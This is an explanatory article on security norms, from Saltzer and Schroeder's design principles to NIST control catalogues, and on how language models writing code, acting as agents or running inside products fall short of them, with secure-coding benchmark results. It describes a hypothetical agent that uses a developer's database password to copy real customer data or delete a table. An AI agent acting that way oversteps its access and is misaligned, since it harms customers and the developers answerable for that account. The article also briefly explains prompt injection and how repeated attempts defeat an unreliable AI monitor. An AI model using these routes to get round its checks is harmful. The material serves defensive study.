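# Security Norms in Engineering Practice and How Systems Built on Language Models Can Violate Them

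## What are security and dependability norms, and where do language models enter a software project?

Security and dependability norms are rules of conduct that engineers expect each other to follow when they build computer systems, whether or not a standard or law requires them. For example, engineers are expected to give each component only the access its task requires, keep data apart from commands, know what a product contains before it ships, have someone else check their work, and keep records of what happened. Engineers developed these norms for projects in which people wrote the code. Large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting it from the text they receive, now write a good deal of the code. They also run commands on developers' machines and work inside finished products. Whether a norm still works depends on the norm and on how the project uses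 the model.

### Security, safety and dependability

Writers differ on how to distinguish security, which concerns adversaries, from safety, which concerns harm. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, distinguishes them by cause, so that security covers methods for preventing failures caused by attacks, and safety covers methods for preventing failures caused by accidents, design flaws or anything else without an adversary. Dependability engineers instead define safety by outcome, as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. An attacker who makes an insulin pump overdose a patient causes a security failure under either approach, but a safety failure only under the definition by outcome. That definition is more useful because the patient's injury is the same whoever caused it.

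It comes from the vocabulary that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out in 2004. Dependability, in their account, is the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. It has five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, as just defined
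- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo repairs and changes

Security shares availability and integrity with this list, restricted to what the system's owner has authorised, and adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure.

The word "justifiably" in that definition means that someone must have grounds for expecting the system to keep working, beyond the fact that it has never failed so far. Avižienis and colleagues also define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Such a system can still fail sometimes, so somebody has to state in advance what is acceptable. The attributes can also conflict, as when a train stays safe by halting at every doubtful signal but often runs late.

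### Fault, error and failure

The same taxonomy distinguishes three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. To see the difference, suppose an online shop lets customers view their old invoices, and each invoice's web address ends in its number. A programmer writes the function that fetches an invoice by number but forgets to check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it.

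The missing check is a *fault*. It is dormant as long as customers click on links to their own invoices, because the function returns the right ones. Every test that imitates this behaviour passes. Then a customer mistypes a digit, and the function loads a stranger's invoice. The program now holds data it should never have fetched for this customer, and that wrong internal state is an *error*. When the page appears on the customer's screen, the system delivers incorrect service, and that event is the *failure*. Many errors never cause a failure. This one would have stayed inside the program if a later step had compared the name on the invoice with the name on the account.

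A *vulnerability*, in these terms, is an internal fault that allows something outside the system to harm it. Someone who changes the digits on purpose to collect other people's invoices is attacking the system, but the attack relies on the same omission as the accidental typo. This is a good reason to treat security and dependability together, at least in the code.

The chain also extends backwards. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001), the forerunner of the taxonomy, begins its software example with a programmer's mental slip, which leads to a failure to write the correct instruction, which leaves a fault in the program. One could go on to ask why programmers make mistakes, and what causes that in turn. The paper acknowledges this and says that the concept of a fault serves to stop the regress. It defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause"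 of an error, and where an investigator stops depends on the investigator's job. This choice has practical consequences when a language model writes the code. If the model leaves out the ownership check, an investigator can locate the fault in the code, in the model's training, in a request that never mentioned ownership, or in the review that approved the code, and each choice points to a different repair.

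Human programmers also write faulty code. The 2001 report estimates that 10 to 300 faults per thousand lines of code arise during development, and that 0.01 to 10 remain after testing and correction. The figures are old and the ranges very wide, but they show that careful teams have long assumed their own code is faulty and organised their work around finding the faults or limiting the damage.

### Norms and their neighbours

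Norms are part of that organisation, though Ludvigsen remarks that nobody has studied them very closely as norms. They are easy to confuse with best practice, the state of the art, standards and laws.

In the shop, the *norm* is that engineers expect each other to check every request for a customer's data, and a colleague who skipped the check would have to explain why. *Best practice* is a well-proven way of meeting that expectation, such as putting the check in one shared piece of code that every request must pass through. Ludvigsen points out that specialists or lobbyists often write best practice down and that diverging views are lost in the process, whereas norms are broader ideas. The *state of the art* refers to the technical defences currently considered the most advanced, not to how a company organises its staff. Ludvigsen's example is two-factor authentication, in which a user proves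 identity in two separate ways. A *standard* is a document published by a recognised body, with requirements against which an assessor can compare a product. A *law* makes requirements compulsory. For example, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum security requirements for products with digital elements and provides for penalties. The same rule can appear at all of these levels, and many rules begin as norms and become more formal later.

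Ludvigsen argues that people follow norms before those norms become binding because a security failure can cost far more than its prevention, and security added late is both more expensive and worse. This explains why a company should want its engineers to follow norms, but it explains less well why an engineer with a deadline would bother, since the company bears most of the cost.

Part of the missing reason is dormancy, since nothing goes wrong on the day the programmer leaves out the ownership check. Colleagues who build on the function cannot tell from its behaviour that anything is missing, so they have to rely on the author's habits, just as the author relies on theirs. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and add that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. An engineer who breaks a norm uses up trust that others have extended without checking.

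A norm that nobody enforces may still be used to judge an engineer's conduct after the first serious failure. The taxonomy distinguishes accidental faults from faults due to incompetence. When people lose money or lives, according to the taxonomy, a board of inquiry or a court will probably have to decide which kind of fault occurred. The only standard available to such a board seems to be what competent engineers expect of each other.

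None of these reasons applies to a language model, which has no money, colleagues or professional standing to lose. When a model's output complies with a norm, the cause must be its training, the text it received, or some check outside the model.

### How a model produces code and commands

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on all the text so far. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. The same process produces code, because code is text and the training data contains a great deal of it. Writing a function takes a few hundred repetitions.

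The same request can give different output because of the random draw, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes. In the invoice function, for example, at the point where the ownership check belongs, the network might give a probability of 0.8 to the token that starts the check and 0.2 to the token that starts the line returning the invoice (these numbers are invented). Unless something later in the text makes up for the omission, about 20 in 100 functions will lack the check, though all 100 will correctly display a customer's own invoices. An operator can reduce the variation by always taking the most probable token, but rewording the request or giving the model another file still changes the probabilities.

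A model's context is all the text it receives at one time, including its instructions and any files, web pages and earlier results that the surrounding software adds. All of it arrives as one sequence of tokens. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone gets the model to follow their instructions by placing text in material it reads.

Commands are also text. A model can write a command that deletes a directory, but the command has no effect until another program passes it to the operating system. A coding agent combines a model with such a program. Christodorescu and colleagues describe agents as models that act for users by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". To start the loop, the program sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as one that reads a file and one that executes a command. The model outputs the name of a tool and the input for it.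 The program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the model outputs an answer instead of another tool call.

The loop improves quality because an agent can run the tests, and the resulting error message becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next attempt. It also gives the agent more authority, since tools need accounts, passwords and access keys, and these are often the developer's own. Christodorescu and colleagues take the case of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where teams keep code and discuss problems with it. The task requires permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, not access to the rest of GitLab or the user's browser session, which may well reach every project the user works on. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue,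 the agent no longer needs permission to write. The developer of a conventional phone app can settle its permissions before anyone installs it because the app has a fixed purpose, but the permissions an agent should have change with each request.

### Author, actor and component

Avižienis and colleagues divide the life of a system into development and use. Among the sources of faults during development, they list human developers and, separately, the tools developers work with. A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a tool that does the developer's work. Ludvigsen likewise distinguishes models in development from models in deployment. Development is worth splitting again, because writing code and acting on a developer's machine go wrong in different ways. A model can therefore have three roles in a project, which are writing code, acting on a developer's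 machine, and running in deployment.

A model acts as an *author* when it produces code that becomes part of the product. In the shop, it writes the invoice function, with or without the ownership check. People and programs can inspect the code before any customer depends on it. Once in use, it behaves like any other code, faults included. Under the definition of trust as accepted dependence, a team that ships the function without inspecting it has trusted the model, regardless of its written policy.

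As an *actor*, a model works through an agent inside the development environment, which includes source files, test machines and cloud accounts. It can cause harm there even if no defective code ships. An agent that has the password to the live database might, while investigating the invoice problem, copy real customers' invoices into a test file or delete a table. These actions take effect immediately, and a later code review will not undo them and may not reveal them.

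As a *component*, a model runs inside the product while customers use it. Suppose the shop adds an assistant that answers questions about bills, and the model's output determines which invoice the software fetches. Customers now write part of the model's context, and some customers are hostile. When the assistant makes a mistake, there may also be no faulty line of code to correct, since the same assistant can handle a thousand questions properly and mishandle the next. Security then depends a good deal on the code around the model. If the invoice function checks who owns each invoice, it will refuse when the model requests someone else's. If the shop relies on the model to refuse people who don't own the invoice, the model is part of the trusted computing base, meaning the parts of a system that must behave correctly for its security to hold.

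One product can involve all three roles, and an agent often both writes code and takes actions in a single session. Separating the roles still helps in interpreting evidence. For example, a measurement of flaws in generated code is little help in predicting what an agent will do with a database password.

### How much code models write

At the companies that build the models, the models now write most of the code. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stated in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The average engineer's daily contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times what it had been in 2024. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set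 of changes, or say how much of the code goes into service without human edits. The 90% figure therefore does not show how closely anyone reads the code. An engineer responsible for 45 times as much code probably does not read it as closely as before.

In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. By October he was calling the number "meaningless", arguing that AI now influences every part of the code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

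Use is less intensive elsewhere but is rising quickly. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 12,794 recently created projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for traces of coding agents, such as their configuration files. By their conservative count, 72% of the new projects had traces, compared with 26% of a larger set of older projects. The sample leaves out very small projects and includes many about AI agents, which probably raises the figure, but the count also misses agents that left no trace. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs made after a project accepts an agent's changes, describes a wider shift from people writing code with an agent's help to agents writing code that people review.

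## How do engineers and standards bodies state the norms?

Engineers write security norms as design principles, catalogues of controls, development process standards and lists of errors to avoid. A principle fits in one sentence and leaves most decisions to the designer. The other forms give an auditor more to check, but each leaves out part of the original idea.

### Design principles

One of the oldest principles that security engineers still cite comes from military ciphers. In 1883, Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use with each other indefinitely. The second, which engineers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The other five were that the cipher be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically; that its users be able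 to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked; that it suit the telegraph; that it be portable and need only one operator; and that it be easy to use, without a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs argued against relying on the secrecy of the material part of a system, such as tables, code books and machines. The key itself stayed secret. If many officers carry a system that depends on this secrecy, any battle that one of them fights in may expose it, even without treachery, so in practice only commanders-in-chief can have it. Some of his contemporaries argued that a cipher need only hold out for three or four hours, since orders soon become outdated. Kerckhoffs answered that messages from a besieged town stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every later one written with the same key.

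In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the same idea to computers and put seven others beside it. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer had drawn the year before from Multics, an early system that many people used at once. Saltzer and Schroeder turned to principles because they had nothing better. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, someone would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. No known method of construction kept all flaws out of a large system, so designers had to rely on experience. The eight principles are:

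- *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use never exercises the improper paths into a system, so people have to look for them by reading the code line by line. One short function that decides who may see an invoice is easier to read than forty scattered checks.
- *Fail-safe defaults* means basing access "on permission rather than exclusion". If the shop forgets to put a customer on the list of people allowed in, the customer complains. If it forgets to put a stranger on a list of people to keep out, nobody notices.
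- *Complete mediation* means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A shop that remembers yesterday's answer to save time has to discard it when a customer's rights change.
- *Open design* is Kerckhoffs's principle again. The shop should be able to publish its checking code and lose nothing as long as passwords stay secret.
- *Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys, held apart, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. One accident or one dishonest person is then not enough.
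- *Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the access the job needs. An airline's reservation agent can cancel a named passenger's booking without being able to print the whole passenger list.
- *Least common mechanism* means minimising what all users share and depend on. A new function belongs in a library that each user can replace, not in the central program that everyone has to trust.
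- *Psychological acceptability* means making protection easy enough that people apply it correctly by habit. If staff have to type a long password every few minutes, some will write it on a note beside the screen.

Saltzer and Schroeder added two ideas from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One was to compare the effort needed to break a protection with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possible values, which is a lot for someone typing at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million per second can try them all in less than half a second. For most protections, though, nobody can calculate the effort, because the attacker gets in through a mistake in the program and nobody knows how long finding one will take. The other idea was to record break-ins reliably instead of preventing them. They doubted this would work, since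 a clever intruder can erase the record.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A designer who breaks one should review that part of the design until any resulting trouble is accounted for or proves unimportant. A designer can therefore break a principle for good reasons, but has much less room to depart from a numbered requirement in a contract.

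### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks everyone who wants to enter. Their simplest working example is a piece of hardware between the processor and the memory. A register holds two numbers, the lowest address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it. If these are 5,000 and 1,000, the hardware blocks any request outside addresses 5,000 to 6,000. This check would be useless if any program could change the register, so a second check lets only the supervisor, the program that manages all the others, load new numbers. A single bit marks whether the supervisor is running. A third check protects that bit by letting an ordinary program switch it on only with an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor.

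Security engineers call such a guard a *reference monitor*. Every access must pass through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse completely. The hardware and the supervisor together form the trusted computing base of this system. If the supervisor loads the wrong numbers, one program can read another's data even though all three checks work. Faults in programs outside the base cannot break the isolation, so designers try to keep as much as possible outside it.

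### Control catalogues

Auditors need something more definite than a warning. The best-known attempt to supply it is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and usually called SP 800-53. It has 20 families of controls, from access control to supply chain risk management. NIST issued release 5.2.0 in August 2025. Each control is a short command with a discussion attached, and many have numbered enhancements that add stricter or more specific requirements.

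Several controls recognisably descend from the 1975 principles. AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify duties that one person should not combine and to set access rights to match. In the shop, whoever requests a refund should not also be able to approve it. AC-6, least privilege, has ten enhancements. CM-3, configuration change control, requires the organisation to decide which changes to a system need control, review each proposed change for its effect on security, approve or reject it, and keep a record. NIST also devotes a family of sixteen controls to audit, covering which events to log, what each record contains and how long to keep it. One of them, AU-9, protects the records, with enhancements for write-once hardware and for storage on a separate machine. These enhancements address much of Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt about intruders who erase the evidence.

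In the 2020 revision, NIST made the controls "more outcome-based" by deleting the party responsible for each one, which had been either the organisation or the information system. The same control can now cover a rule for staff or a feature of a machine, but the organisation has to work out for itself who is responsible for meeting it.

Many controls also contain blanks. One enhancement of AC-6 lets only certain people access certain security functions and information, and leaves the organisation to specify the functions, information and people. FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, fills in the first two blanks in *Access Control*. It specifies all functions not publicly accessible and all security-relevant information not publicly available. It doesn't specify the people, so the cloud provider has to name them.

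### Process standards

Controls mostly describe a system and the organisation that runs it, while process standards, such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), describe how to build software. NIST planned to finish a new version of the SSDF by the end of March 2026, but in April its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed version 1.1, from 2022, as final.

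The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into preparing the organisation, protecting the code, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. It breaks each practice into tasks, with examples for each. The design review task is to have the design checked by "a qualified person (or people) who were not involved with the design", by automated processes, or by both, and each organisation defines "qualified" for itself. The draft adds practices for continuous improvement and for reliable updates, including a way to undo an update that fails. Booth and colleagues specify outcomes rather than tools, and they do not want companies to use the framework as a checklist. It therefore suits both a bank and a two-person firm, but two companies can both follow it and do quite different things.

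Makers of industrial control equipment, such as the controllers in a water plant, use a stricter document, IEC 62443-4-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets requirements for a supplier's development process, and an outside body can certify that the supplier meets them. Its content overlaps a good deal with the SSDF. Booth and colleagues say they introduce no new practices, and they link many of their tasks to IEC clauses. For example, they link storing code under restricted access to three clauses on security management.

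### Lists of errors

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered catalogue of the ways engineers violate these norms. The non-profit MITRE maintains it and regularly publishes a Top 25, ranked by how often each weakness causes recently reported vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are. The forgotten ownership check in the shop is an example of CWE-639, in which a user reaches someone else's record by changing the value that identifies it.

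OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, restates such errors as positive requirements in its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). Each requirement begins "Verify that" and then states a property that a tester can confirm. Both lists are far more specific than a principle, and they make it hard for an engineer to claim not to have known about a familiar mistake. But they cover only errors that somebody has already described, and a Top 25 reflects products in general, so the worst weakness in a particular product may not be on it.

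### Grades of obligation and kinds of evidence

Writers of standards use verbs to mark how binding a sentence is. In international standards, *shall* introduces a requirement that a product or company must meet to claim conformity. *Should* introduces a recommendation that a company can depart from with reason, and *may* gives permission. IEC 62443-4-1 relies on *shall* and the SSDF on *should*. In ordinary English, *may* can also express possibility, as when Booth and colleagues define a task as an action that "may be needed". SP 800-53 uses plain commands such as "employ" and "prevent". These are not binding on their own, but they have the force of *shall* when a law, a contract or a programme like FedRAMP adopts them.

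A company can show that it has met a requirement by test, inspection, audit or reasoned argument. To test the ownership check, someone logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. The test is easy to repeat, but it covers only the routes the tester thought of. Inspection means reading the code, which can reveal a route that no tester tried. Saltzer and Schroeder thought inspection essential for that reason, but it gets harder as the code grows.

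Auditors check records, for example to see whether a second person approved each change. They can establish that a review took place but not that the reviewer paid attention. In July, the security non-profit CIS and the industry forum SAFECode published a guide (CIS and SAFECode, 2026) that links SSDF practices to the records a team can show an assessor. The two organizations also want teams to test and review AI-generated code in the same way as code that people write.

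When a claim is too broad for any of these methods, an engineer writes an argument that states the claim, lists the evidence and explains why the evidence supports it. The calculation about four-letter passwords is a small example. Safety engineers need such arguments for failures so rare that no test could run long enough to count them. An argument can cover everything that matters, but it is only as reliable as its weakest step, and only a competent reader can find that step.

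### Least privilege from principle to audit

Suppose the shop's invoice function connects to the live database through an administrator's account, which can read, change and delete everything. Customers see the right invoices and nobody complains.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The function breaks this principle because it has more privileges than it needs to read invoices. They reasoned that a mistake in a program with few privileges does little damage, and that if a privilege is misused, there are fewer programs to investigate. They did not say who decides what the job is, or how finely to divide the privileges.

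Control AC-6 settles part of this by defining the job as an assigned task. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a public copy of the catalogue, gives the wording, which allows only authorised accesses that are "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". The control covers processes acting for users, and its discussion, reproduced in *AC-6 Least Privilege*, extends it to development as well as operation. The wording omits the reasons for the rule. Authorisation is also easier to check than need, because an assessor can quickly find a signed form authorising the administrator's account but has to understand the function to judge whether it needs that account.

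One of the enhancements is easier to check. FedRAMP's version prohibits software from running with more privileges than the person running it, unless the provider has explicitly documented the exception. An auditor can list the exceptions on a server and compare them with the documentation. However, the rule limits a program to its user's privileges, not to those its task requires. If an administrator starts the invoice function, it can have all the administrator's privileges and still comply.

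Booth and colleagues advise developers to identify the minimum functionality that needs elevated privileges, put it in separate modules, and run everything else with lower privileges. The shop would give the invoice function an account that can only read invoices, and would move deletion into a maintenance program. Developers can act on this advice immediately, but it is only an example under a task about standard security features, so a company can follow the framework without doing it. Booth and colleagues also apply least privilege to stored code, which only authorised "personnel, tools, and services" should reach, and to developers' own machines.

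CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, describes the resulting fault. A typical case is a program that raises its privileges to create a folder, hits an error, and skips the line that should have lowered them again. Reviewers in different companies can use the number to refer to the same mistake, and a scanning tool can search for some of its patterns. The tool cannot determine from the code what the program was supposed to do. It may also miss a database account with rights that the program never uses, because those rights are granted in the database's settings.

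Finally, an auditor can ask for the written list of permissions that the invoice function needs, print the permissions its account has, and report any that are not on the list. The auditor can also use the account to try to delete an invoice in a test copy of the database, which should refuse. Both checks give a yes or a no, and another auditor would get the same answer. Neither shows that the written list is as short as it could be. A function that shows customers each other's invoices would also pass both checks, because its account is supposed to be able to read every invoice. That fault violates complete mediation, and an auditor who checks only least privilege will not find it.

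### What the norms take for granted

The norms in these texts allow for careless engineers and dishonest users. Kerckhoffs expected the enemy to capture equipment, and a rule requiring two keys makes sense only if one keyholder might be careless or corrupt. But the norms do require that somebody can say in advance what each person and each part is meant to do. Otherwise, nobody can work out the least set of privileges, and an auditor has no list to compare with the account. An invoice function meets this condition easily, but a coding agent meets it much less well because its task changes with each request.

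They also assumed that a part which behaves correctly today will do the same tomorrow. The auditor sees the database reject one deletion and reasonably concludes that it will reject the next, because it applies a fixed rule. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that hardware, operating system kernels and reference monitors have traditionally been predictable in this way, and that an attacker can exploit a monitor that is wrong 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once. Predictability was never total. Saltzer and Schroeder already mention attackers who wait for the hardware to fail, but an attacker could not cause that failure by rephrasing a request.

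Finally, someone has to be answerable for what happens. Saltzer and Schroeder write that access is granted to a principal, which they define as "the unit of accountability in a computer system", and they describe a user as the individual accountable for a set of activities. Booth and colleagues likewise want every change to the code to be traceable to an individual account, and suggest making one senior leader or leadership team accountable for releasing software. In each case the record contains an account, and the organisation relies on the person responsible for that account to explain what happened. When an agent works with a developer's password, the log correctly shows the developer's account, but the developer may have no idea why the agent deleted the table.

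## Does code written by models meet secure-coding norms?

Code written by language models usually works, but it often lacks defences that engineers expect in each other's code. The best models write code that both works and is secure about three times in four when researchers ask for short, self-contained functions, but about one time in four when the tasks come from vulnerabilities in real software.

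### How researchers detect a missing defence

Functional tests, which imitate ordinary use, reveal few missing defences. The shop's invoice function, for example, passes them with or without the ownership check. Researchers therefore also run security tests on the same code. These tests attack the program and check whether the attack succeeds. Researchers need both sets because a program that does nothing would pass every security test. The secure pass rate is the share of tasks on which the code passes both sets.

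Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, applied this method to coding agents. Their benchmark, LSCBench, starts from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. Of these, 115 are public, and security experts adapted the other 35 from Java code at their own companies. The researchers made three tasks from each vulnerability by removing the affected functions, the whole files, or a large part of the source tree, for a total of 450 tasks in seven languages. In each task, an agent had to rewrite the missing code from a specification that described what the code must do but never mentioned security. The agent could read the rest of the project, build it and run it, but it had no internet access, could not ask questions and had only one attempt.

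Security tests can be faulty too. Wu and colleagues kept a vulnerability only if the original code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and discarded any test that the resulting code passed. This check was needed because many of the tests that came with the public vulnerabilities only searched the source for certain words.

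Five of the six agents produced working code on 87% to 91% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 73.6%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure pass rate, 25.1%, followed by GPT-5.6-Sol at 24.7%. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional rate, 91.3%, but the lowest secure pass rate, 16.4%. A team that accepted Claude Fable 5's code whenever it worked would have shipped a vulnerability in 297 of the 450 cases. The model's score may slightly understate the quality of its code because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some attempts.

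Success at one size was a poor predictor of success at another. Claude Fable 5 wrote secure code at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities, and no other agent did so for more than 8%. Taking more steps did not help much. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many steps as Claude Fable 5 but secured fewer tasks.

### An importer that accepts too much

One of the Java tasks shows how careful work can still leave a vulnerability. The agent had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. According to the specification, each file is "parsed as YAML into a mapping", and the programmer chooses the parser.

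A YAML file can contain tags that name the kind of object a value should become. The default parser in the Java library creates whatever objects the tags name, including ones that write to the server's disk or open network connections. Anyone who can upload a YAML settings file can therefore make the server do things its owner never intended. This violates the norm of keeping data apart from commands. The library also has a safe parser that rejects such tags and takes no more work to use.

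Kimi-K3 read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines using the default parser, and compiled them. It then wrote its own tests, which showed that the service would report success after receiving a corrupt archive. It fixed the bug and extended the tests to 33 checks, none of which used a hostile file. The code passed all 33 checks and all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests.

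Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 both used the default parser and failed the same four tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe alternative and passed every test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used the default parser, but its code did not compile.

### Defences in the code and policies outside it

Results differ widely between families of weakness. This table gives the secure pass rate for each family, pooled over the six agents Wu and colleagues tested.

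| Weakness family | What goes wrong | Secure pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes outside the memory meant for its data | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | A file name leads outside the intended folder, or an upload is of a dangerous type | 24.3% |
| Injection | Input becomes part of a command, query or page | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Loading stored data creates objects that an attacker chose | 19.0% |
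| Access control | Someone reaches data or functions without the right to | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts values it should refuse | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | A user makes the server fetch something it should not | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | A response reveals data it should withhold | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where the defence comes from. Agents do best when the defence is part of writing the code well, and worst when it depends on an unstated policy.

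One example from the top of the table is libheif, an image library. Some images in a file refer to other images, and the task was to write a function that follows these references. A malformed file may contain an image with an empty list of references. Five of the six agents wrote code that handles this case. Qwen3.8-Max never discussed the problem in its working notes, but it wrote a loop that stops when the list runs out, as a competent programmer would anyway.

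An example from near the bottom comes from LocalAI, an application that runs AI models on a user's own server. The agents had to write a function that fetches the content at a given address, which may point to a file on the server. In the repaired version, the function checks that the file is inside the folder where the application keeps its models. All six agents left this check out. GPT-5.6-Sol tested its work carefully, but only with files inside that folder. Nothing in the function itself shows which files a stranger may read, because that is a decision about the product.

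The shop's ownership check is also a policy, though a more obvious one. LSCBench has seven vulnerabilities of this type (CWE-639). The agents' code worked in 98.4% of attempts, but it both worked and passed the security tests in only 19.8%.

The explanation doesn't fit every result. Code injection, in which a program runs input as code, seems to be a local mistake, yet agents avoided it in only 4.9% of attempts. They did much better, at 34.7%, when the program had to run a system command, because the common habit of passing the parts of a command separately is also a defence.

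Norms apply even when a specification doesn't mention them, so the tasks near the bottom seem fair even though an agent that cannot ask questions has no certain way to learn which files are private. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a programmer who is unsure of the policy should refuse access. Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 tended to allow access when the specification was ambiguous.

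A small test in April had similar results. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions. Their requests included some security rules, such as who may use the administrator's pages, and left other decisions open. The agents passed 92% to 96% of the tests of stated requirements with FastAPI, a framework that handles much of the security itself, but averaged 73% to 75% with Next.js, which provides less. Nobody had requested a limit on repeated login attempts, and no agent added one. Agents rejected weak passwords in only three sessions. But all 12 applications prevented file names from leading outside the upload folder, which nobody had requested either. Twelve sessions are too few for precise rates, but the agents probably don't limit login attempts by default.

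Models seem to write less secure code when requests are vague, even if the missing details have nothing to do with security. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks, from an expert's precise description to a novice's rough idea. None of the versions mentioned security, and all four were about the same length. The vaguer the request, the more often the models wrote insecure code. A model has to fill each gap with an assumption, and some assumptions are unsafe.

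### Vulnerable code from memory

Some of the vulnerabilities are copied from training data, which includes old versions of open-source projects with flaws that were later fixed. When a model receives a specification for part of a well-known project, the most probable output may be the project's own code, including the flaw.

Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each agent. Claude Fable 5 reproduced the original code word for word more often than any other agent. GPT-5.6-Sol also often reproduced the original and sometimes loosened a strict check in the process. In the libheif task, only GPT-5.6-Sol failed to handle the empty list, and its function had the same structure as the vulnerable original.

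It is hard to tell how much of the failure copying explains. The 35 Java vulnerabilities come from company code that the models are unlikely to have seen. Claude Fable 5 had a higher secure pass rate on those (34%) than on the public ones (about 22%), as one would expect if copying caused much of its failure. But GPT-5.6-Sol did worse on the Java ones, at 16% compared with 27%. The Java tasks also contain a different mix of weaknesses, so the comparison is rough. Both agents still failed most of the Java tasks, where they probably had nothing to copy.

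### Why the benchmarks disagree

Other benchmarks give much higher figures. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran current models on two of them in October. CWEval has 119 tasks, each asking for one short function. BaxBench has 392 tasks, each asking for the back end of a web application (the part that runs on the server), and it includes attacks on the finished application. Kadam tested three closed models, which their makers do not release for download: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. With one attempt per task, they had secure pass rates of 73% to 75% on CWEval and 56% to 59% on BaxBench.

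SusVibes gives results closer to those of LSCBench. Its tasks come from changes that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects. The security company Endor Labs has extended it to 200 tasks from 108 projects and publishes a ranking, the Agent Security League. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the best result among entries up to the end of May is 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in the Cursor editor. Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so it has an interest in low scores, but the LSCBench figure is almost the same.

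| Benchmark | What the model writes | Where the tasks come from | Best secure pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | One short function | Researchers designed them | 75% |
| BaxBench | The back end of a web application | Researchers designed them | 59% |
| SusVibes, extended | Part of an existing Python project | Vulnerabilities in real projects | 24% |
| LSCBench | Part of an existing project, in seven languages | Vulnerabilities in real projects | 25% |

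The amount of code does not seem to explain LSCBench's lower figure. The average CWEval solution has 10 lines, compared with 155 for the smallest LSCBench tasks and 4,120 for the largest, but size has no consistent effect within LSCBench. Between the smallest and largest tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's secure pass rate rises from 20.0% to 30.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's falls from 22.7% to 16.0%, and the other four models' rates change by less than five points. BaxBench also asks for a whole back end, and its figure is more than twice that of LSCBench.

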